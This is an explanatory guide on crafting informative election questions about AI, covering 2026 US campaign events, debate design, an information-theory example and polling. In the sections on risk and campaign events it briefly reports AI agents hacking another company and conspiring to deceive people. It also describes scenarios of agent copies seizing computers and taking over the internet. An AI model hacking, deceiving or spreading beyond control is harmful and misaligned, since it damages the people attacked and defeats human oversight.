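# Questions to ask voters and candidates about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence

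## Why AI became an election issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. In 2026 it became a campaign issue in the United States, from town ballots to Senate races, and possible 2028 presidential candidates are already taking positions on it. Some politicians think AI could kill people on a large scale, while the president calls that fear a hoax. Some want the federal government to slow AI companies down, while others think this would let China take the lead. Writing questions that bring out these disagreements requires some knowledge of the technology and of the year's events.

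### Frontier models and agents

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, explain a blood test and write a computer program. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, train frontier models by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the network gives useful output. Training and running the models takes data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity.

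While a chatbot answers questions, an AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software, websites or other tools. If someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program, it opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again until the program works.

AI has improved quickly at programming. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. He saw similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. AI research consists largely of programming, so models that program well also speed up the development of their successors. Politics moves more slowly. A senator who won a full term in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, longer than the four years Amodei describes, and will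 probably vote on AI systems that nobody could describe during the campaign.

### Catastrophic risk, everyday harm and benefit

"AI risk" can mean catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems or a lasting loss of human control. It can also mean everyday harm that already reaches individuals or towns, such as fraud, injury to a child or a higher electricity bill. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, named medical research and automation among the possible benefits, and deadly viruses, economic upheaval and help for terrorists among the dangers. Medical research and deadly viruses are linked because understanding how viruses infect people helps in making both vaccines and weapons.

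The same goes for software. Almost every large program contains flaws, and some of them let intruders in. Finding one takes skill and patience. A specialist reads the code, guesses which case the programmer forgot, then feeds the program unusual input and watches what breaks. An AI agent can do this too, at little cost and without needing rest.

A hospital could use such an agent to find a flaw in its own records system, which staff could then repair to make patients' records safer. A thief could use the same agent to exploit the flaw before staff repair it, and lock the records until the hospital pays. That would be an everyday harm, of a kind that criminals inflicted on hospitals long before they had agents. The risk becomes catastrophic if thousands of copies search power stations, banks and telephone networks for flaws all at once, whether on a hostile government's orders or nobody's,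 and use every computer they capture to run more copies.

The agent has the same skill in each case. The cases differ in who directs it, how many copies run, how quickly the defenders make repairs, and whether anyone can switch it off. A candidate who promises to ban dangerous AI has therefore not said whether the hospital may keep its agent, and one who promises to "unleash innovation" has not said who is responsible for what the thief does.

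Some risks don't fit neatly into these three categories. One layoff is an everyday harm, but layoffs across a whole economy in a few years would be larger, though still far short of mass death. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, also worry about the economic danger of concentrated investment, the political influence of very rich technology firms, and the decay of journalism and education, none of which obviously belongs in any of the three. The categories still help people notice when a candidate answers a question about extinction by talking about chatbots and homework.

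### From local protests to a national argument

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Writing about the coming midterms in March 2026, Sanders and Schneier expected the issue to grow but saw few leaders in either party taking a strong stand. The opposition they found was local. In Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina, Michigan and other states, residents, including Trump voters, were fighting data centers over the environment and electricity prices.

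Trump issued a fuller AI order in June. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and people cited the incident for the rest of the campaign. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes the attack as one of a series of hacks in which agents conspired to deceive people.

The argument became national within about ten days in September. Early in the week of September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. On Friday, September 11, Joe Benton announced that he was leaving a safety team at Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, Choe (2026) quoted Benton's account of former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take over if their companies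 stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Amodei published an essay the next day, September 12, asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet and, without guardrails, do hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Anthropic had begun one part of his plan alone, Choe reported, but the other parts needed the rest of the industry and governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same weekend and asked Washington to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds AI, had also called for more oversight.

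How much weight should a voter give to warnings from people who sell AI? They know their own systems better than outsiders do, and a slowdown would cost them money, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But they might also gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Amodei did give dates for his warning, March to September 2027, well before the next presidential election. If nothing happens in that period, that would not prove him wrong, because he was describing what could happen without guardrails.

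Trump responded on Monday, September 14, with a string of posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster." He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him by telephone that there was too much alarm. Huang also had a stake in the debate, because Nvidia sells chips for data centers.

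Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious of the companies' calls for oversight, but for a reason that fits poorly with the president's. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the calls felt to him like a "Trojan horse," because heavy rules could shut out smaller competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, whereas Vance worried that regulation would entrench them. Both men resist new rules, but they might well answer differently if asked about a rule that exempted small companies.

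### How other politicians responded

Many Democrats saw a political opportunity. At a rally on the weekend of September 12 and 13, before Trump's Monday posts, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that a capable president would send inspectors into the AI laboratories, demand legislation and lead the world toward a treaty. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania asked in a September 17 speech for federal rules on independent oversight and transparency. The next day Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight and on requiring developers to be able to shut down their AI systems (often called a kill switch). Both governors admitted that a state has limited power over a global technology. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona planned a bill to create a fund, with contributions from AI companies, to support workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Senator Ruben Gallego,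 also of Arizona, spoke of "a true existential threat" and wanted a select committee.

The same events prompted these proposals, but they address different problems. Kelly's fund is meant to help workers who lose their jobs, while a kill switch is meant to stop an AI agent that is out of control.

The parties did not divide cleanly either. In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, told a town hall on September 11 that "we need to all hit pause." His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, called for a slowdown on September 14, the day Trump called the danger a hoax. Colvin reported that El-Sayed wanted a halt to frontier research, a new regulator, the conversion of AI companies into public benefit corporations (companies with a stated public purpose besides profit), and bans on using AI to deny medical care, hire or dismiss people, or fire weapons. Rogers wanted time for the government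 to catch up and set "stricter protocols and guardrails," but did not specify them.

Congress did not act before the midterms. As the Senate entered its last week before the vote, the most it could plausibly pass was a rather toothless measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### The November vote

By late October, political groups were arguing over whether AI mattered to the election. Advocates of stronger safeguards said it did and industry-backed groups said it did not, each giving the answer that suited them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) takes a position between the two. The industry-backed groups were right about salience, which is how much an issue affects a person's vote, as opposed to what the person thinks about it. In one national poll, fewer than one in two hundred voters named AI or data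 centers as the most important issue.

Campaigns still acted as though AI influenced votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee posted messaging that mentioned AI and data centers for almost half of the key battleground races. An ad in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction. Some Republicans also raised AI, including Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Yet Curi (2026) observed in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the super PACs on both sides of the AI fight (committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates) mostly kept AI out of their ads.

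On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate, counting two independents, and an estimated 259 of 435 in the House (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Many towns and counties voted the same day to restrict data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping the Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The polling supports Hashim's view, although AI could add to voters' worries about bills, jobs and corruption even if they don't name it to pollsters.

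Victory speeches are weaker evidence. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) includes one by Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio and said, "I do not work for data centers." Hendrix was looking for speeches that mentioned these subjects, so the collection cannot show how common they were. Winners may also be wrong about what helped them win.

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong law in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Stevenson calculates that Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the law, partly because defeat could make him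 change advisers, but that is a guess about how he would react. In 2027, the most useful people to question may be the Republican senators who have not yet taken a position.

Attention has already moved to the 2028 presidential election. On December 1, Stokel-Walker listed the leading potential candidates as Republicans Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis, and Democrats Newsom, Ossoff, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. Vance has the longest public record on AI. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he set out four aims: American leadership in AI, resistance to excessive regulation, no ideological censorship by AI systems, and gains for American workers. He was still arguing against heavy regulation in September 2026, after the summer's hacks.

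### What a candidate would do and what voters want

At a rally in New York's 17th congressional district on September 16, the Democratic candidate Cait Conley vowed to ban data centers, and the audience cheered. Colvin reported that nobody there spoke directly about AI more broadly or its risks. A listener could have left without knowing how Conley would vote on a bill to test frontier models, or whether the ban would be national and permanent.

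The cheering is just as hard to interpret. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill and lost a congressional primary that summer, told Colvin that people channel all their concerns about AI into the fight against data centers because that is where AI, for the first time, "is meeting democracy." If Bores is right, one person in that crowd may have been worried about electricity bills, another about jobs and a third about human extinction, and a construction ban would not address all three concerns equally well.

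Finding out what candidates would do is a different task from finding out what voters want. Candidates have votes and donors to think about and often arrive with prepared answers, so the questioner has to ask what specific action they would take. Rogers and El-Sayed both asked for a slowdown, and each could fairly be asked which companies would have to stop, for how long and under what law. Most voters have no such reason to shade their answers, but many have never thought about the issue. An interviewer who presses them as hard as a candidate will usually get an answer, but it may be an opinion they formed while hearing the question.

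## What makes a question informative, and how debates can ask it

Candidates risk little by agreeing about AI. In September 2026 the two candidates for governor of California, Democrat Xavier Becerra and Republican Steve Hilton, agreed that AI safety was important. Neither would commit to the safety guidelines that Governor Newsom had just issued, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*. An interviewer who asked only whether AI safety mattered would have gotten the same answer from both men without learning what either would do as governor.

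### Five kinds of answer

People can answer a question about AI in at least five ways, so a candidate who wants to avoid one kind of answer can give another.

| Kind | What the candidate gives | A question that draws it out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What they think is true or will happen | "Do you expect an AI company to lose control of one of its systems in the next five years?" |
| Value | Which good thing they would give up for another | "If an AI system made better diagnoses than doctors but nobody could explain them, would you want hospitals to use it?" |
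| Priority | What they would do first with limited time, money and favors | "Which of your other bills would you put off to pass one on AI in your first year?" |
| Position | Whether they are for or against a policy | "Should Congress require government testing of frontier models before release?" |
| Commitment | A promise to take a named action that others can later check | "Will you cosponsor a testing bill by June 30?" |

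Two candidates may both believe that AI could kill millions of people, yet one wants a new federal agency and the other expects the agency to make things worse. A question about risk therefore doesn't show which policies a candidate supports. A legislator can also hold a position for twenty years without spending even an afternoon working on it, so debates need a separate question about priority.

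Several of these kinds came up within one hour on October 21, when Adam Hamilton, a Democrat and longtime pastor, debated Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, in Kansas. *Kansas Senate Rivals Clash Over Trump, AI Regulation, And Gender* (Scott, 2026) reports that Hamilton called AI a potential existential threat, which is a belief, and wanted a federal regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is a position. When pressed to name specific regulations he would support, he said, "You know what? I'm not sure, to be honest."

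In the same debate, Hamilton pledged not to support Chuck Schumer for majority leader. That pledge at least named an action, although voters could not have checked whether he kept it, because senators elect their party leaders by secret ballot. He had a strong reason to be definite, since Marshall kept telling the audience that Hamilton would be "beholden to Chuck Schumer forever," as the Johnson County Post's *‘Control of the Senate goes through Kansas’* (2026) recounts. Hamilton's vague answer about AI rules probably did not hurt him, though one about Schumer would have.

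Commitments are the easiest answers to check, but a promise about one bill does not cover the next one. A senator's beliefs and values are a better guide to later votes, though it is harder to judge whether the senator lived up to them.

### An example in numbers

A question is informative if candidates with different intentions are likely to answer it differently. It doesn't have to be hostile or technical.

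Imagine 1,000 candidates for Congress, of whom 500 would vote for mandatory government testing of frontier models and 500 would vote against it. An interviewer who knows nothing else about a candidate should put the chance of a vote for testing at 50%. The interviewer asks, "Do you support safe AI?" and 98% of the supporters (490 candidates) say yes, but so do 95% of the opponents (475 candidates). Supporters are 51% of those who said yes, so a yes raises the interviewer's estimate by one percentage point.

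Suppose the interviewer had asked, "Would you vote for government testing before release if it delayed products by three months?" This time 80% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents say yes, because some supporters object to the delay and some opponents want to please the interviewer. A yes comes from 400 supporters and 75 opponents, so it raises the estimated chance that a respondent is a supporter from 50% to 84%. A no comes from 100 supporters and 425 opponents, so it lowers the chance to 19%.

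Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this gain in bits. One bit is what a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. In this example, a question that sorted supporters from opponents without error would provide one bit. The testing question provides 0.33 bits on average, and the safe-AI question provides 0.005, about one sixty-seventh as much.

The calculation compares the interviewer's uncertainty before and after the answer. If *p* is the chance that a candidate would vote for testing, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when *p* is 50%. It falls to 0.63 bits after a yes to the testing question and to 0.70 after a no. The chance of a yes is 47.5% and of a no 52.5%, so on average 0.67 bits remain and the answer removes 0.33.

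A no to the safe-AI question would be quite revealing. Only 10 supporters and 25 opponents give that answer, so it lowers the estimated chance that a candidate is a supporter to 29%. But an interviewer would expect to hear it from only one in 28 candidates.

How informative a question is also depends on what the interviewer already knows. If a senator voted for a testing bill last year, the testing question will probably just confirm that position, and the time would be better used for another question.

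### Five rules for writing the question

The gap between the two questions comes mostly from opponents, 95% of whom say yes to one and 15% to the other. Most rules for writing a good question are ways to lower the share of opponents who say yes without also lowering the share of supporters who do.

The first step in writing an informative question is to name an action, such as voting for an AI testing bill. An honest opponent of testing would have to say no to that, but could say yes to "safe AI" because they may think safety comes from competition or better engineering.

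The question should also state a downside. Nearly everyone likes testing if it has no downside, so the question includes a three-month delay to find out who would still support it. The questioner has some influence over the result, since a three-day delay would produce more yeses and a three-year delay far fewer. The figure should be one that both sides would accept as realistic. If there is no such figure, the questioner can ask for the longest delay the candidate would accept.

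A question should ask about an action that the office allows. A US senator votes on federal bills and a governor signs state ones, while a county commissioner may decide whether a data center gets its permit. A candidate for governor who is asked about a treaty with China can at best state a belief. Beck (2026) reported in *How should Arizona handle data centers?* that data centers deeply divided the candidates for Arizona attorney general, but an attorney general mainly enforces laws and goes to court. A useful question for that race would be whether the candidate would sue a developer or utility that broke its promises to customers, and under which law.

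Both answers should also be respectable. If the moderator asks, "Will you protect our children from killer AI?", or if the audience boos anyone who hesitates, opponents will say yes to avoid embarrassment. If this pressure raises the share of opponents who say yes to the testing question from 15% to 60%, 300 opponents join the 400 supporters, and a yes raises the estimate only to 57%. The usual remedy is to include a good reason for each answer in the question, such as catching a dangerous model for yes and getting a medical tool to patients sooner for no.

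The last way to make a question more informative is to prepare a follow-up. Of the 475 candidates who said yes to the testing question, 75 would vote no. The interviewer then asks all 475, "Who should run the tests, and could the testers block a release?" If 70% of the real supporters have an answer, because they have thought about it, and 20% of the others do, then 280 supporters and 15 opponents will answer. A candidate who says yes and can answer the follow-up is therefore 95% likely to vote for testing. One who says yes but has no answer is still a supporter two times in three. On these assumptions, Hamilton's "I'm not sure" is weak evidence that he would have voted against AI regulation, and much stronger evidence that he had not worked out what it should contain.

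These rules have drawbacks. Politicians learn to refuse hypothetical questions, sometimes for good reasons, because a bill's details matter. A candidate who supports testing might still vote against a badly written testing bill. A narrow question also covers only one vote. "It depends" can be a good answer if the candidate explains what it depends on, so the questioner should ask.

### The chatbot question and the open question

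In the spring of 2026, moderators in New York's Democratic congressional primaries asked candidates about their own use of AI. The local channel NY1 asked when each candidate had last used an AI chatbot and what they had asked it. City & State's *How are New York’s congressional candidates using AI?* (2026) contains fourteen answers from four debates, and all but one describe recent use. Antonio Reynoso had used the chatbot Claude to make an invitation list for his wedding vow renewal. George Conway had looked up a senator's impeachment vote in the taxi on the way to the debate. The exception was Claire Valdez, who had never intentionally used a chatbot.

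By the rules above, this is a poor question. It names an action, but the action is unrelated to serving in Congress and involves no tradeoff. Alex Bores, who had championed an AI safety bill, used Claude to prepare for the debate, and so did rivals who had not championed one. Ryan Adams, a political consultant, told City & State that the question is really about whether candidates do their own thinking. That may be worth knowing, but a candidate who had left all their thinking to a chatbot would be unlikely to admit it on television. Jack Schlossberg used the question to attack Bores in both of his debates.

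Still, the question takes fifteen seconds and requires no background to follow, so a moderator could keep it as an opening. A candidate who has just said they used Claude that morning is well placed to say whether its maker should be free to release the next version without an outside test.

Candidates in Michigan faced the opposite problem, a policy question with almost no limits. Before the August primary, The 'Gander, a local news outlet, asked every major Senate candidate, "What's your stance on data centers and AI policy?" It gave them a week to reply and asked no follow-ups. *We asked Michigan's US Senate candidates about data centers and AI* prints the three replies it received. Mallory McMorrow wrote that Michigan would lead in innovation and protect the environment: "we can, and will, do both." Haley Stevens wanted a "clear, responsible policy framework" and listed her work on technology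 bills. Almost any candidate from either party could probably have signed both statements.

Abdul El-Sayed's reply was more definite. He wanted federal standards under which data centers would pay the full cost of their energy without raising anyone else's rates. But the question covered two subjects, and he addressed only one, saying nothing about the danger of the models themselves. By September 11 he was telling students that everyone needed to pause. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have thought so all along and had no reason to say it in reply to an open question. Mike Rogers did not reply, and he too later called for a slowdown, so his silence would have been a poor indication of his position.

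Open questions still show what a candidate thinks of first when nobody steers them, which is some evidence of their priorities. All three Michigan Democrats thought first of jobs, building or innovation.

### The autumn debates

Two exchanges in a 2026 general-election debate went very differently and can be compared almost side by side. *Marshall, Hamilton clash over tariffs, agriculture at State Fair debate* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that when Hamilton and Marshall met at the Kansas State Fair on September 12, both saw great potential in AI and wanted safeguards. Hamilton said this might be "one place where we both agree." They also had to respond to President Trump's proposal to pay every adult $5,000, at an estimated cost of more than $1 trillion. Hamilton rejected it, and Marshall would not take a position until he had studied it.

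The dividend question included an action and a price, and it separated the candidates within a minute or two. It also included Trump's name, which probably helped separate them. The candidates' agreement on AI did not last. In October, when the discussion was about regulation, Marshall wanted a "light touch" and Hamilton said that was not enough, a disagreement that had presumably existed all along.

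Hamilton asked one of the better AI questions of the campaign. At the State Fair, Marshall supported letting counties impose moratoriums (temporary bans) on building new data centers. Hamilton asked how Marshall could also favor tax benefits for data centers. A senator could consistently encourage construction in general and let counties opt out, but Marshall would have had to explain that.

Elsewhere the argument was mostly about data centers. Candidates for governor discussed them in debates in Oregon (Merison, 2026, *Tina Kotek and Christine Drazan clash over data centers in Medford debate*), Michigan (Lee, 2026, *Benson, James spar over data centers, cost of living*) and Pennsylvania (CBS News, 2026, *What did Shapiro-Garrity debate reveal about Pennsylvania's gubernatorial race?*). Candidates for lieutenant governor of Alabama did the same in late October (Hedgepeth, 2026, *In a Rare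 Statewide Debate, Alabama Candidates Spar Over Data Centers*).

Electricity bills explain much of this. Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of adults thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January.

The moderators' exact questions are harder to find than the candidates' answers. Scott and Jacobs both quoted the Kansas candidates at length but only paraphrased the questions. Without the wording, a viewer cannot tell whether an answer was vague because of the candidate or because of the question. Broadcasters could easily fix this by publishing their questions the same night.

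AI was not a leading subject either. The fact-checking service Verum Signal rated 1,212 claims from 25 debates in 12 states between September 30 and October 28. In its report *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026), health care comes first, followed by immigration, energy, government budgets and foreign policy. The report lists the three most common topics for 22 of the debates, and AI is not on any of the lists, though energy is on six and may include some talk of data centers. The count could understate AI's share a little, because it covers only checkable claims, and much of what candidates say about AI concerns the future.

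### Two ways of not disagreeing

In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff accused his opponent, Representative Mike Collins, of voting for tax breaks that data center developers were using. Roll Call reported that Collins answered that he favored "local control." That is a position on who should decide where data centers go, and it leaves out what Collins would do as a senator. Senators don't decide local zoning, but they do vote on federal tax breaks, so a moderator could have asked whether he would vote to repeal the ones developers were using.

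Maine's candidates preferred the word "guardrails." Gurley (2026) observed in *Downvoting Data Centers in Maine* that it had become the default for many lawmakers because it sounds more soothing than "regulation." At a forum in the week of October 12, Senator Susan Collins and her Democratic challenger, Troy Jackson, agreed that data centers must not raise other customers' bills or affect the water supply, and that local agreements mattered.

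But a Senate vote only weeks earlier might well have divided them. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have encouraged states to make data centers pay for the electrical grid upgrades they need, stalled in September after Democrats objected that it was too weak. Collins supported the bill. A moderator could have asked Jackson whether he would have voted to take it up or held out for a stronger one, and asked Collins what she would do for customers in a state that ignored the encouragement.

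In the final Maine debate on October 15, a protester interrupted Collins to shout about AI and data centers, and security removed the protester. Collins joked that this was one of Jackson's supporters, and Jackson told her to shut up. Gurley noted that the debate never returned to data centers. Two weeks later, people were still talking about the insult, according to CBS News' *How political debates became high-risk and low-reward in the viral era* (2026).

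### Debates, town halls and interviews

Debates have two advantages over other formats. The candidates face the same question at the same time, and each has an opponent with good reason to point out a weak answer. But candidates can refuse to take part. CBS News found that half of the 2026 Senate races and a third of the races for governor would have no debate between the major-party candidates.

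Candidates agree to town halls more readily because they face no opponent on stage and often have a friendly crowd. Town halls can also cover subjects that moderators neglect. At El-Sayed's event at Michigan State University on September 11, discussion turned to the existential risk of AI, and he went well beyond calling for a pause. *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (Roth, 2026) reported that El-Sayed wanted to regulate AI firms like public utilities, with partial public ownership and some elected or appointed board members.

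Following up is difficult at a town hall because the person who asked has usually lost the microphone by the time the answer ends. People who attend as a group can agree beforehand that whoever speaks next will repeat an unanswered question. Someone with only one chance to speak should ask a question that includes both the action and its downsides.

Long interviews fall somewhere between the two. In June 2026 a nonprofit called Regulating AI announced a series of 20 half-hour episodes with candidates and officeholders. Chowdhury (2026), in *'AI on the Ballot' series aims to spotlight candidates' views*, reported that both nominees in a race would get the same invitation, format and airtime, and that all guests would learn the topics in advance. Advance notice makes answers better informed but also more rehearsed, so it works best if the host shares the topics and keeps the follow-up questions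 private. Guests would also receive the full recording and short clips to use as they liked, which is a sensible way to attract candidates but gives a guest who wants good clips a reason to avoid saying "I'm not sure."

The closest precedent for a debate entirely about AI is Science Debate, a campaign that asked the 2008 presidential candidates to debate science and technology. About 38,000 people signed its appeal and sent in more than 3,400 questions, which the organizers cut to 14. Barack Obama and John McCain answered them in writing but never held the debate. Obama and Mitt Romney did the same in 2012, as did Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, with 20 questions.

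The campaign usefully got the candidates on the record about subjects that moderators rarely raised, and written questionnaires have other strengths. But a staff member can write the answers, and no one can interrupt them. The candidates had no reason to accept the harder format when an easier one was available and nobody punished them for declining. Organizers who want AI discussed on stage will probably do better by asking for part of a debate that is already scheduled.

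### Whether debates make a difference

Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, looked for the effects of 56 television debates. They used surveys from 62 elections in 10 countries since 1952, in which the same people were interviewed before and after the vote. By comparing how people planned to vote with how they voted, they estimated that between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the last two months before an election. If debates helped voters decide, people interviewed just after a debate should have been closer to their final choice than people interviewed just before it, but the study found no such difference.

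Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2020), in *Debates*, found much more hopeful results in Sierra Leone. Before the 2012 parliamentary election, they filmed debates between candidates in 14 constituencies, then showed the films at 112 of 224 polling centers, chosen at random. Where the films were shown, people knew more about politics and the candidates, and their votes matched their own policy views more closely. The candidates who did best in the debates gained about five percentage points in vote share there.

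The debates also affected the politicians. Candidates campaigned harder in the places that saw the films. After the election, members of parliament from constituencies with debates spent about two and a half times as much on verifiable development projects as members from similar constituencies without debates. The spending comparison covers only 28 constituencies, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

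These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the debates that Le Pennec and Pons examined were between national leaders in rich countries, whom voters had been hearing about for months. In Sierra Leone, many voters knew little about the people running for parliament, so they could learn a lot from two hours of film. The methods also differ, since the experiment compared whole communities with and without a screening, while the surveys included many people who had not watched the debate. The average effect across the 56 debates was zero, but a few of them could still have mattered.

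A presidential debate in 2028 will probably resemble the debates that had no effect on votes. Asking about AI in a debate for the House or a state legislature may be more like the debates in Sierra Leone, because most voters will never have heard the candidates' views on AI. This is a guess that no experiment has tested. Even if a debate changes no votes, it can produce a recording of a candidate's promise that journalists and opponents can use for years.

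### Twelve minutes on AI

The following segment is for two candidates for the US Senate.

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | The moderator explains in plain words what a frontier model is |
| 0:30–4:00 | Testing: 30 seconds for the question, 60 for each answer, 30 for each candidate's follow-up |
| 4:00–7:30 | Electricity: the same timing |
| 7:30–9:30 | Each candidate asks the other a question about AI, with 15 seconds to ask and 45 to answer |
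| 9:30–12:00 | Commitment: 30 seconds for the question, 45 for each answer, 15 for each candidate to clarify |

On testing, the moderator would ask, "A bill would require the government to test the most capable AI models before release. Assume this would delay each model by three months. Supporters think the delay is worth it to catch a dangerous model. Opponents think it would slow medical research and help China. Would you vote for the bill?" Before anyone speaks, both candidates would write yes, no or undecided on a card and hold it up, so that the second to speak can't switch to the first one's answer after hearing the audience applaud it.

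The moderator's follow-up depends on what the candidate wrote on the card. If the candidate wrote yes, the moderator asks, "If a model fails and the company wants to release it anyway, who decides?" If the candidate wrote no, the moderator asks, "What would have to happen for you to change your vote?" If the candidate wrote undecided, the moderator asks, "What do you still need to find out?" If the candidate doesn't answer the follow-up, the moderator repeats it once and moves on.

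On electricity, the moderator asks whether the candidate would have voted the same way as the state's current senators in the most recent Senate vote on the subject. In 2026 that could have been the vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, and by 2028 there will surely be a newer one. If the candidate says yes, the moderator asks what the bill fails to fix. If the candidate says no, the moderator asks what is the weakest bill they would accept.

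The two minutes of cross-questioning are the riskiest part and could easily turn out like the exchange in Maine. They are worth including because a candidate has often studied an opponent's record more closely than the moderator has, as Hamilton had studied Marshall's views on data centers.

The closing question is, "Name one thing you will do about AI by the end of next June that a viewer could look up, and one thing you would put off to do it." It asks candidates for both a commitment and a priority. A candidate who answers that they will "work with both parties" gets the 15 seconds to say what they would work on.

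Twelve minutes is a fifth of an hour-long debate, which is a lot for an issue that few voters put first in 2026. A station that can spare only three and a half minutes should keep the testing question, the cards and the follow-ups.

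## What voters should be asked

In September 2026, a pollster asked 1,502 registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about. AI came last, but half of the voters thought it was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The pollster was working for a new organization launched by the AI safety advocate Alex Bores. The ranking is easier to believe because such a group has no reason to want AI in last place.

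The two results are consistent because "too fast" expresses concern, while the ranking measures salience. A poll can also measure policy preference, which is what people want the government to do, and whether they still want it once the question states a tradeoff. A parent might worry about AI, want the government to test new models, oppose the tests if they delayed a cancer drug by a year, and vote based on grocery prices. All four answers would be honest, and a campaign could use any of them in an advertisement.

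### What AP-NORC found

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran one of the better-designed polls of the campaign. They interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, about two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and President Trump called the danger a hoax. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, while many cheaper polls rely on volunteers who sign up online.

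Labow (2026) reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of about 2.1 points, but weighting the answers to match the population reduces precision. This poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. The margin covers only random sampling error, and a badly worded question can distort the results far more.

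Sixty-four percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, a difference within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party.

Pollsters also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about half gave that rating to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China. So at least three in ten people must have rated both human control and innovation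 highly. Nobody had to choose between the two, so the poll cannot show which those people would choose if they conflicted.

September's news probably did not create these opinions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up only six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. General mood is harder to measure. In March, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. A June poll of likely voters did not offer "both" as an answer, and it found that 56% were more concerned and 18% more excited. The polls also differed in sample and month, so the missing answer may explain only part of the reversal.

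### How an urgent issue can decide so few votes

After the November election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent," its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Fox News asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40% said extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent.

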